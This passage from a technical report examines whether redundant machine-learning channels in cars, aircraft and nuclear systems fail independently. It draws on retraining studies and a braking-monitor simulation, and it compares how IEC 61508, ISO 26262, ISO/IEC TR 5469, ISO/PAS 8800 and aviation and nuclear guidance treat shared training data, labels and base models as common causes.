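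Someone must also decide what the right output was. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. To tell which, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

### Retraining one channel

Developers often retrain learned components, and a test result applies only to the version tested. In the TIGARS project, Bloomfield and colleagues measured the effect of retraining on a network that classified computer communication sessions as clean or as attacks. They trained it on 40% of a dataset of about a million sessions, and later retrained it with another 40% added. On 170,603 separate test sessions, accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but the retrained network misclassified 784 sessions that the earlier one had classified correctly. Bloomfield and colleagues call these *regression faults*, after the software term for a repair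 that breaks something else.

The 784 sessions are less than 0.5% of the test set but nearly half of the retrained network's errors, which is the proportion that matters for a safety case. By the published accuracies, retraining reduced the number of errors from about 3,900 to about 1,700, so it corrected roughly 3,000 and introduced 784. If failures shared with a second channel had been counted before the retraining, the count would have given no information about these new errors.

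A new error does the most damage where the other channel is already weak. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a car that measures distance with a lidar and with a stereo camera that relies on a neural network. The network may compensate for a certain kind of lidar failure before retraining but not afterwards. Suppose the lidar channel fails on 10 of 1,000 scenes, and retraining reduces the camera channel's failures on those 1,000 scenes from 23 to 10. The number of scenes that both channels get wrong could still rise from one to five.

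Bloomfield and colleagues did not test this with a real camera and lidar, and say only that their observations do not rule it out. They found regression faults in groups of networks too, although retraining improved the groups on average. They know of no theory that guarantees the benefits of retraining will outweigh the new faults.

Some of the checking is easy. A developer can run the old and new versions of the network on the same recordings, list every input that only the new version gets wrong, and see which of those the other channel also gets wrong. But if the developer then uses those recordings to improve the network, the next test needs new ones.

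### What training does to a safety monitor

Several of the designs for self-driving cars pair a learned driver with a simpler monitor that brakes in an emergency. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, 2022) showed in a simulator that if a monitor prevents, say, 76% of crashes with one version of the driver, that figure may not hold for later versions.

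Terrosi and colleagues' controller was a single neural network that learned to drive by trial and error. The monitor, which had no learned parts, located obstacles with a lidar, estimated their relative speed and braked if the car got too close. The researchers saved the controller at five stages of training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios without the monitor. They then replayed the same drives with the monitor on and let it brake during the last two seconds before each crash. The table compares the second and fifth versions.

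| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km without monitor | Crashes prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

In the heavier traffic, the fifth controller crashed 26% less often than the second when each drove without the monitor, but 18% more often when each drove with it. Averaged over all four traffic settings, the crash rate with the monitor rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometre. An assessor who assumed that the monitor still caught the same share of crashes would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low.

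The share of crashes that the monitor fails to prevent is the conditional probability from the earlier calculation, the probability that the second channel fails when the first has. In normal traffic it rose from 24% to 43%. Training can cause such a rise. Suppose the controller makes 80 simple mistakes, of which the monitor catches 90%, and 20 difficult ones, of which it catches 20%. The monitor misses 24 of the 100. Training then reduces the simple mistakes to 20, but the difficult ones rise to 28. The controller now makes 48 mistakes, but the monitor still misses about 24, so the car is no safer than before.

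The simulated car was extremely unsafe without the monitor, crashing every two to three and a half kilometres even with the best controller. The study followed only one course of training, and the car became safer over the whole of it, since the first controller was worse than the fifth in every setting. The simulation prevented the monitor from causing accidents, so it left out the danger of unnecessary braking. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur and do not estimate how common it is. Such proof is enough to refute a safety argument that assumes the effect cannot occur. They conclude that engineers must reassess the whole architecture each time the learned component changes.

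This result qualifies the case for a conventional guard. An unchanged, fully conventional monitor became less effective because the mix of situations reaching it had changed. A figure such as "the guard handles 9,999 of 10,000 mistakes" is an average over that mix, so retraining can invalidate it. Bansal and colleagues' obstacle detector avoids this problem because its guarantee depends on geometry, not on the mix of mistakes.

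### Reusing evidence from an earlier version

Restarting testing after each update would be very expensive, so statisticians have asked how much an earlier version's record can count as evidence for the new one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) considers a car that must be shown, with 95% confidence, to have no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If the old version has driven about 69 million miles without a fatality and the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new one needs no further road testing. If the assessor is only 99% sure, the new version must drive about 19 million miles without a fatality, more than a quarter of the original distance.

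Old evidence counts for much less when the assessor is less sure that the new conditions are no worse. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving. Hazardous situations make up 14% of the winter scenarios and 9% of the summer ones, so the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no worse. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the guaranteed confidence that the car fails in at most one scenario in 1,000 is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises it to 89.9%. In this example, 1,000 old scenarios replace only about 120 new ones, and the benefit of still more winter driving levels off. The paper names retraining as another change that makes old evidence doubtful, but leaves changes to the system itself for later work.

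For a redundant system, the assessor must believe that the new *pair* of channels is no worse than the old one. The simulated controllers showed that better test scores for the retrained channel do not establish this.

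## What standards and regulators accept as independence

Testing can rarely prove that two highly reliable channels fail independently, so assessors rely on standards to decide how much credit to give a redundant design. The current definitions neither name shared training data, labels or base models as common causes nor exclude them. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines a common-cause failure as the result of one or more events that make separate channels fail at the same time. ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for cars, refers to a single event or root cause. This wording more clearly covers a flaw such as a dataset without any cyclists at dusk, which is plainly a root cause but harder to call an event.

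### The common-cause factor in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For a function that acts only on demand, SIL 2 allows between one failure in 1,000 demands and one in 100, and each higher level is ten times stricter.

When engineers add a second hardware channel, they estimate a common-cause factor, β (beta), the share of one channel's dangerous failures that also disable the other. They score the design on a checklist of items such as physical separation, diversity and staff training, and a higher score gives a lower β. For two channels, the basic values run from 0.5% to 5% for processing electronics and from 1% to 10% for sensors and actuators.

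If each channel fails on a demand with probability p, then, leaving out the standard's terms for test intervals and repair times,

P(both fail) ≈ ((1−β)p)² + βp

The first term covers separate failures that happen to coincide, and the second covers failures with a shared cause. When p is small, β has almost the same effect as the failure correlation ρ. Suppose each channel fails on one demand in 500, which is in the SIL 2 range.

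| β | Both channels fail | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 250,000 | better than SIL 4 |
| 2% | 1 in 23,000 | SIL 4 |
| 5% | 1 in 9,700 | SIL 3 |
| 10% | 1 in 4,900 | SIL 3 |
| 60% | 1 in 830 | SIL 2 |

The value of 60% is close to the correlation that Gottschalk and colleagues measured between letter-reading networks trained on separate data. An engineer who assumed 10%, the highest basic value for sensors, for two such networks would claim SIL 3 for a pair that stays in the SIL 2 range and fails about six times as often as claimed.

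In IEC 61508, however, the β factor covers only random hardware failures, such as a worn part. A gap in training is a design fault, which the standard calls *systematic*. It gives no failure rate for systematic faults and instead requires stricter development methods at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). Two redundant elements developed to one level can together count as the next level up if a common-cause analysis shows that they are sufficiently independent. A designer may take this step only once, so two SIL 2 elements can never count as more than SIL 3, which limits the harm if the analysis is wrong.

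### Splitting a requirement in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. A designer can split an ASIL D requirement between two redundant elements, for instance by developing both to ASIL B, or one to C and the other to A. The two elements must be sufficiently independent, and identical copies generally do not qualify. Morikawa and Matsubara knew of no other way to lower a requirement's level once the hazard analysis has set it. Without a split, they write, every redundant learned component may need the safety measures of the original level.

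Suppose the requirement that a car brake for pedestrians is rated ASIL D, and a camera channel and a lidar channel could each perform the whole function at ASIL B. The engineers must then carry out a dependent-failure analysis, looking for single causes that could disable both channels and for failures that could spread from one to the other. They remove each cause they find or show that they have controlled it.

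| Shared by both channels | Possible joint failure | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | a short circuit stops both | separate supplies |
| Clock signal | both use outdated measurements | separate clocks and a cross-check |
| Labelling program | both networks learn to ignore dark objects | separate annotators for one channel |
| Base model | both inherit the same blind spot | a different base model and a count of joint misses |

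Any experienced engineer would find the first two causes, but the last two come up only if somebody asks how the networks were trained. If the engineers overlook the labelling program, the car has two channels developed to ASIL B that do not together meet ASIL D.

The analysis is qualitative and leaves the independence of the two designs to judgment. ISO 26262 sets no maximum failure correlation, so an engineer who counts the cases that both designs miss has no limit to compare the count with. Engineers can calculate random hardware failures, and the target for these stays at the ASIL D level even when the requirement is split.

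### How aviation gives credit

Civil aviation makes a similar trade with development assurance levels, which run from E up to A. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) explains that these levels govern how rigorously a company develops a part. In a typical design, engineers develop a simple monitor to level A and the complex function it watches to level C. Designers may take credit for this arrangement only once, so if they have used it for a whole system, they cannot use it again for the parts inside.

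Fenn and colleagues name three requirements for applying this arrangement to a learned function when the whole must meet level A. The learned function must itself reach at least level C, the monitor must detect all of the function's failure conditions in all operating conditions, and none of the function's failures may disable the monitor. Physical separation and similar measures could meet the last requirement. Fenn and colleagues think it unclear whether anyone can meet the other two, because engineers have no broadly accepted way to determine a learned component's failure rates or demonstrate its assurance. They mention one project whose members claimed to have determined such rates but did not publish the details of their method.

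A monitor can also lose its independence by sharing ordinary software with the learned function. The learned function usually receives images that other code has already resized or filtered. If the monitor uses the same images, an error in that code affects both, so engineers must develop the code to the monitor's integrity level. They may be tempted to skip this because the code looks like part of the less critical function.

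Fenn and colleagues list data as a kind of diversity, along with functional, physical and design diversity. "Data" could mean training data or only the readings a system receives in flight, and diversity in each protects against different failures.

Europe's aviation rules for learned components were still in preparation in 2026. The *Concept Paper* from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets objectives for AI that assists people or works in a team with them. Companies can use it to prepare for certification, but EASA states that it is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". One of its aims is to make training and verification data correct and representative. That improves each dataset, but two channels trained on the same good dataset still share its gaps.

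EASA published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the consultation would last three months and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation.

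Industry is writing a companion standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, for developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's August 2025 presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the joint committee began work in 2019 and aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June 2026, still listed ED-324 as under development.

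### ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is the most explicit text on learned channels. As a technical report, it gives guidance but sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

TR 5469 recommends combining redundancy with diversity and lists eight ways in which redundant AI components can differ:

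- the development team
- the labelling rules
- the formulation of the problem
- the training data
- the hardware
- the sensors
- the methods of self-checking
- the AI technology itself

An official document therefore covers two of the three shared causes, at least by implication. If using different training data and labelling rules counts as diversity, sharing them reduces it. The third, a shared base model, is not on the list. An assessor could include it under "AI technology", but a developer could answer that two networks with different final layers already differ in technology.

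An annex that applies the tables of IEC 61508 to AI accepts a learned component as a monitor if developers have trained it differently or used another algorithm. It advises them to consider diversity in the training data as well as in the software.

Other advice in TR 5469 is less careful. Its description of N-version programming assumes that independently trained models are "unlikely to produce erroneous results for the same test cases". Knight and Leveson rejected the corresponding assumption for hand-written programs in a 1986 experiment, and the measurements on vision networks contradict it for learned models. TR 5469 also says that any one of three architectures can be sufficient: a conventional backup, a conventional limit on the AI's actions, or a vote among redundant learned components. Bloomfield and Rushby would accept a vote only alongside a conventional guard.

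TR 5469 also gives an example of a monitor that depends heavily on the component it monitors. Developers train a simpler "student" network on the monitored network's outputs, then use the student with labelled data to estimate how far to trust those outputs. If the monitored network overlooks people in wheelchairs, the student learns from outputs with the same omission, and the labelled data can correct this only if they include wheelchair users. Elsewhere TR 5469 tells developers to consider how independent a learned monitor is of the primary system, and they would need to do so here.

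### Evidence from simulation

For a safety argument that relies on redundant networks, TR 5469 recommends verification and validation, with simulation to demonstrate "the absence of common cause failures". No simulation can demonstrate complete absence. About three million random scenes without a joint failure would show, with 95% confidence, that two networks fail together on no more than one scene in a million. This result would apply only to the kinds of scene that the simulator produces.

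Simulator tests can miss sensor failures, as the TIGARS project found with a golf cart whose lidar was supposed to detect obstacles in the camera's blind spot. Bloomfield and colleagues tested the cart in a fully virtual environment and in a laboratory, where the real vehicle ran on rollers in front of printed panels. In the laboratory, the lidar sometimes failed to detect an obstacle in the blind spot or misjudged its distance, which never happened in the simulator.

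The simulator also ran too slowly to reproduce the whole lidar signal, so the team used only the front 15 degrees on either side, which they judged would not affect their virtual tests. They attributed the problems that appeared only in the laboratory to bought-in equipment behaving differently from what had been assumed. A safety case built on simulation alone would have counted the lidar as a backup for the camera in a place where both could fail.

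Laboratory tests can mislead too. The camera's network often identified a printed picture of a car as a bed, probably because of the white space around it. That error did not occur in the simulator and might never occur on a road. Evidence for or against joint failures is therefore stronger if it comes from more than one kind of test.

ISO and IEC are working on a technical specification, TS 22440, to succeed TR 5469. TR 5469 offers only advice, but an assessor could refuse a design for violating a requirement in TS 22440. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, the first part will set requirements for AI in safety functions, for conventional functions that protect AI systems, and for AI tools that help to design safety functions. Engineers are to use it alongside existing functional safety standards. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial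 intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and a worked example

In December 2024, ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), an AI supplement to ISO 26262. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses and changes too fast for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptable risk. The document instead gives principles for a safety argument that each project must write for itself. It also adapts the redundancy patterns of TR 5469 to cars.

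ISO sells the publicly available specification (PAS) for 227 Swiss francs. The free preview, which contains the table of contents and the introduction, shows that one annex compares ISO 26262 with the needs of machine learning and another covers architectural measures, but not whether either annex treats shared data or a shared base model as a common cause.

Some of the requirements of PD ISO/PAS 8800 are public in a worked example from the British standards body BSI, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), which follows a network that detects road signs. Developers must justify their choice of architectural and development measures by arguing that the combination is effective. They must also analyse their datasets for gaps, find the causes and take countermeasures. An engineer could apply both requirements to a dataset that two channels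 share, but Hawkins's summary does not mention that case.

In the example, the developers start from a base model that had served in a self-driving truck, because this makes training faster and cheaper. Hawkins justifies the choice by the similarity of the driving scenes, which is a reasonable argument for one network. But the vehicle processes information in several parallel channels. If a second channel also started from the truck's network, both could inherit the same weakness, even though the justification would still be true for each channel.

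People who did not work on the network create its verification data. This protects against developers choosing easy tests, but the people are more independent than the data. When testers lack real images of difficult conditions, they make them by altering existing images. Adding fog to an image will not supply an unusual sign that the original collection lacks.

The example also contains redundancy between frames, because the car sees each stop sign in many of them. The network must detect a sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. If misses in different frames were independent, the network would miss a sign in ten consecutive frames about once in ten trillion signs. But a network that detects 19 out of 20 signs in every frame, and never detects the twentieth because snow covers it, also meets the requirement. The designers of the whole vehicle must therefore measure how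 often misses fall on the same sign.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear guidance has the most detailed vocabulary for diversity, but it predates the current use of machine learning. NUREG/CR-7007, a 2010 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, sorts the differences between channels into seven attributes: design, equipment manufacturer, logic-processing equipment, function, life cycle, signal and logic. "Life cycle" refers to the companies and teams that do the work, and "signal" to the physical quantities the channels measure. Engineers compare a proposed combination of these differences with strategies from nuclear plants and other industries.

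The seven attributes do not include training data, labels or base models. If two companies adapted the same base model to run on different chips and read different sensors, the channels could still differ in manufacturer, processing equipment, life cycle and signal. A careful assessor could raise the shared base model under "design" or "logic", but nothing in the list would prompt them to.

In September 2024 the British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators published a paper on developing AI systems for nuclear applications. It offers high-level principles and does not set licensing requirements.

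### The documents compared

| Document | What counts as diversity | Shared data or models named? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (in force) | differences in technology, design and people, among others | no | common-cause analysis, with a scored checklist for hardware |
| ISO 26262 (in force) | sufficiently independent elements; identical copies generally do not qualify | no | qualitative dependent-failure analysis |
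| TR 5469 (published guidance) | eight kinds of difference | training data and labelling rules, but no base model | verification, validation and simulation |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (published) | redundancy patterns adapted from TR 5469 | not shown in the free preview | an argument that the chosen measures are effective |
| Aviation practice, as Fenn and colleagues describe it | functional, physical, design and data diversity | "data", without further detail | development assurance levels and independence between parts |
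| NUREG/CR-7007 (published guidance) | seven attributes | no | comparison with earlier diversity strategies |
| TS 22440, ED-324 and NPA 2025-07 | wording not final when last reported | wording not final | wording not final |

### The National Academies and earlier proposals

The US National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) examines how safety engineering must change for learned components. It concludes that these components are not yet good enough for safety-critical work, because their training gives too little weight to rare cases and cannot guarantee steady performance in all conditions. In a passage on deliberate attacks, the committee writes that redundancy helps in deterministic systems but that learned components will need new defences.

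The committee recommends breaking the operating conditions into scenarios and checking performance in each. Engineers could also count joint failures in each scenario, which would expose a pair of channels that works well on average but fails together in fog. The committee also wants the people who verify a component to be separate from its developers, to write their own data requirements and to collect their own data. This goes further than separating the teams because it makes the same gap in the data less likely to affect both training and testing.

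The committee is too optimistic about another proposal, to have several teams write the requirements independently and treat good agreement as an important sign that the requirements are valid. Agreement rules out many accidental slips, but if no team thinks of people in wheelchairs, all the teams will agree on an incomplete list, just as separate programmers made errors on the same inputs.

The National Academies also recommend a novelty detector for every learned component, to raise an alarm when an input is unlike anything in training. They explain that the detector can fail because a network learns to represent only the differences that mattered for its training task, so it may miss an object that is new in some other respect. If the detector depends on the same training data as the component it protects, one gap in that data can cause both a wrong answer and a missing alarm. A safety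 case that multiplied the failure rates of the component and the detector would then be treating them as independent without good reason.

In an earlier proposal for fitting learned components into the existing standards, Morikawa and Matsubara compared five approaches: a safety monitor, redundant components, an assessment of the training process, a measured rate of dangerous failures and a record of safe use. If engineers use a monitor, they must analyse how it and the learned component could fail together and remove the causes. The monitor then carries the full integrity level, and the learned component can count as having no safety role.

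Morikawa and Matsubara also hold that engineers must revalidate the whole learned system after any retraining, because they cannot trace what a change in the weights affects. TR 5469 is more lenient and makes full revalidation depend on the impact of the change. For redundant channels, the stricter rule is safer. Terrosi and colleagues' simulations showed that a better controller can make an unchanged monitor less effective, and an impact analysis limited to the controller would not reveal this.

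### Whether general wording is enough

The standards arguably need no new wording. They define common-cause failure by its effect, so the definition covers causes that were unknown when it was written. A list of causes would soon be out of date, and developers might treat it as complete. On this view, if an engineer leaves a shared dataset out of a dependent-failure analysis, the fault is in the analysis rather than the standard. TR 5469 supports this view because it applies the older tables to AI with few changes. It also recommends a step-by-step failure analysis of the training process, which could reveal that two networks depend on the same labels.

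Assessors may examine only what their checklists mention. A company can truthfully document separate teams, code, chips and power supplies, and an assessor can tick every item without learning that both networks came from the same base model. In IEC 61508's hardware checklist, points for diversity lower the assumed β. An assessor who applied that method to learned channels could give credit for differences that barely affect how often the networks fail together.

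The first reading also has a problem with disclosure. Engineers can analyse a shared cause only if they know about it, and a supplier may not reveal which model or data it started from. In Kim and colleagues' study, language models from two companies made nearly identical errors, although no connection between the models has been published. A specific requirement to disclose base models, datasets and sources of labels would help an assessor whose supplier withholds the model's history, whereas a general duty to consider all common causes does not.

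The first reading is right about what the definitions permit, but the second is a better guide to writing requirements, because a named cause is harder to overlook and gives the assessor grounds to demand documents. Naming the cause would not settle how much credit to give for removing it. In Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments on letters, separate training data lowered the correlation but hardly changed how often the networks failed together. A standard that gave credit for different datasets alone would have rewarded that change, so it would also need to require a count of joint failures in each operating condition, repeated after each retraining.
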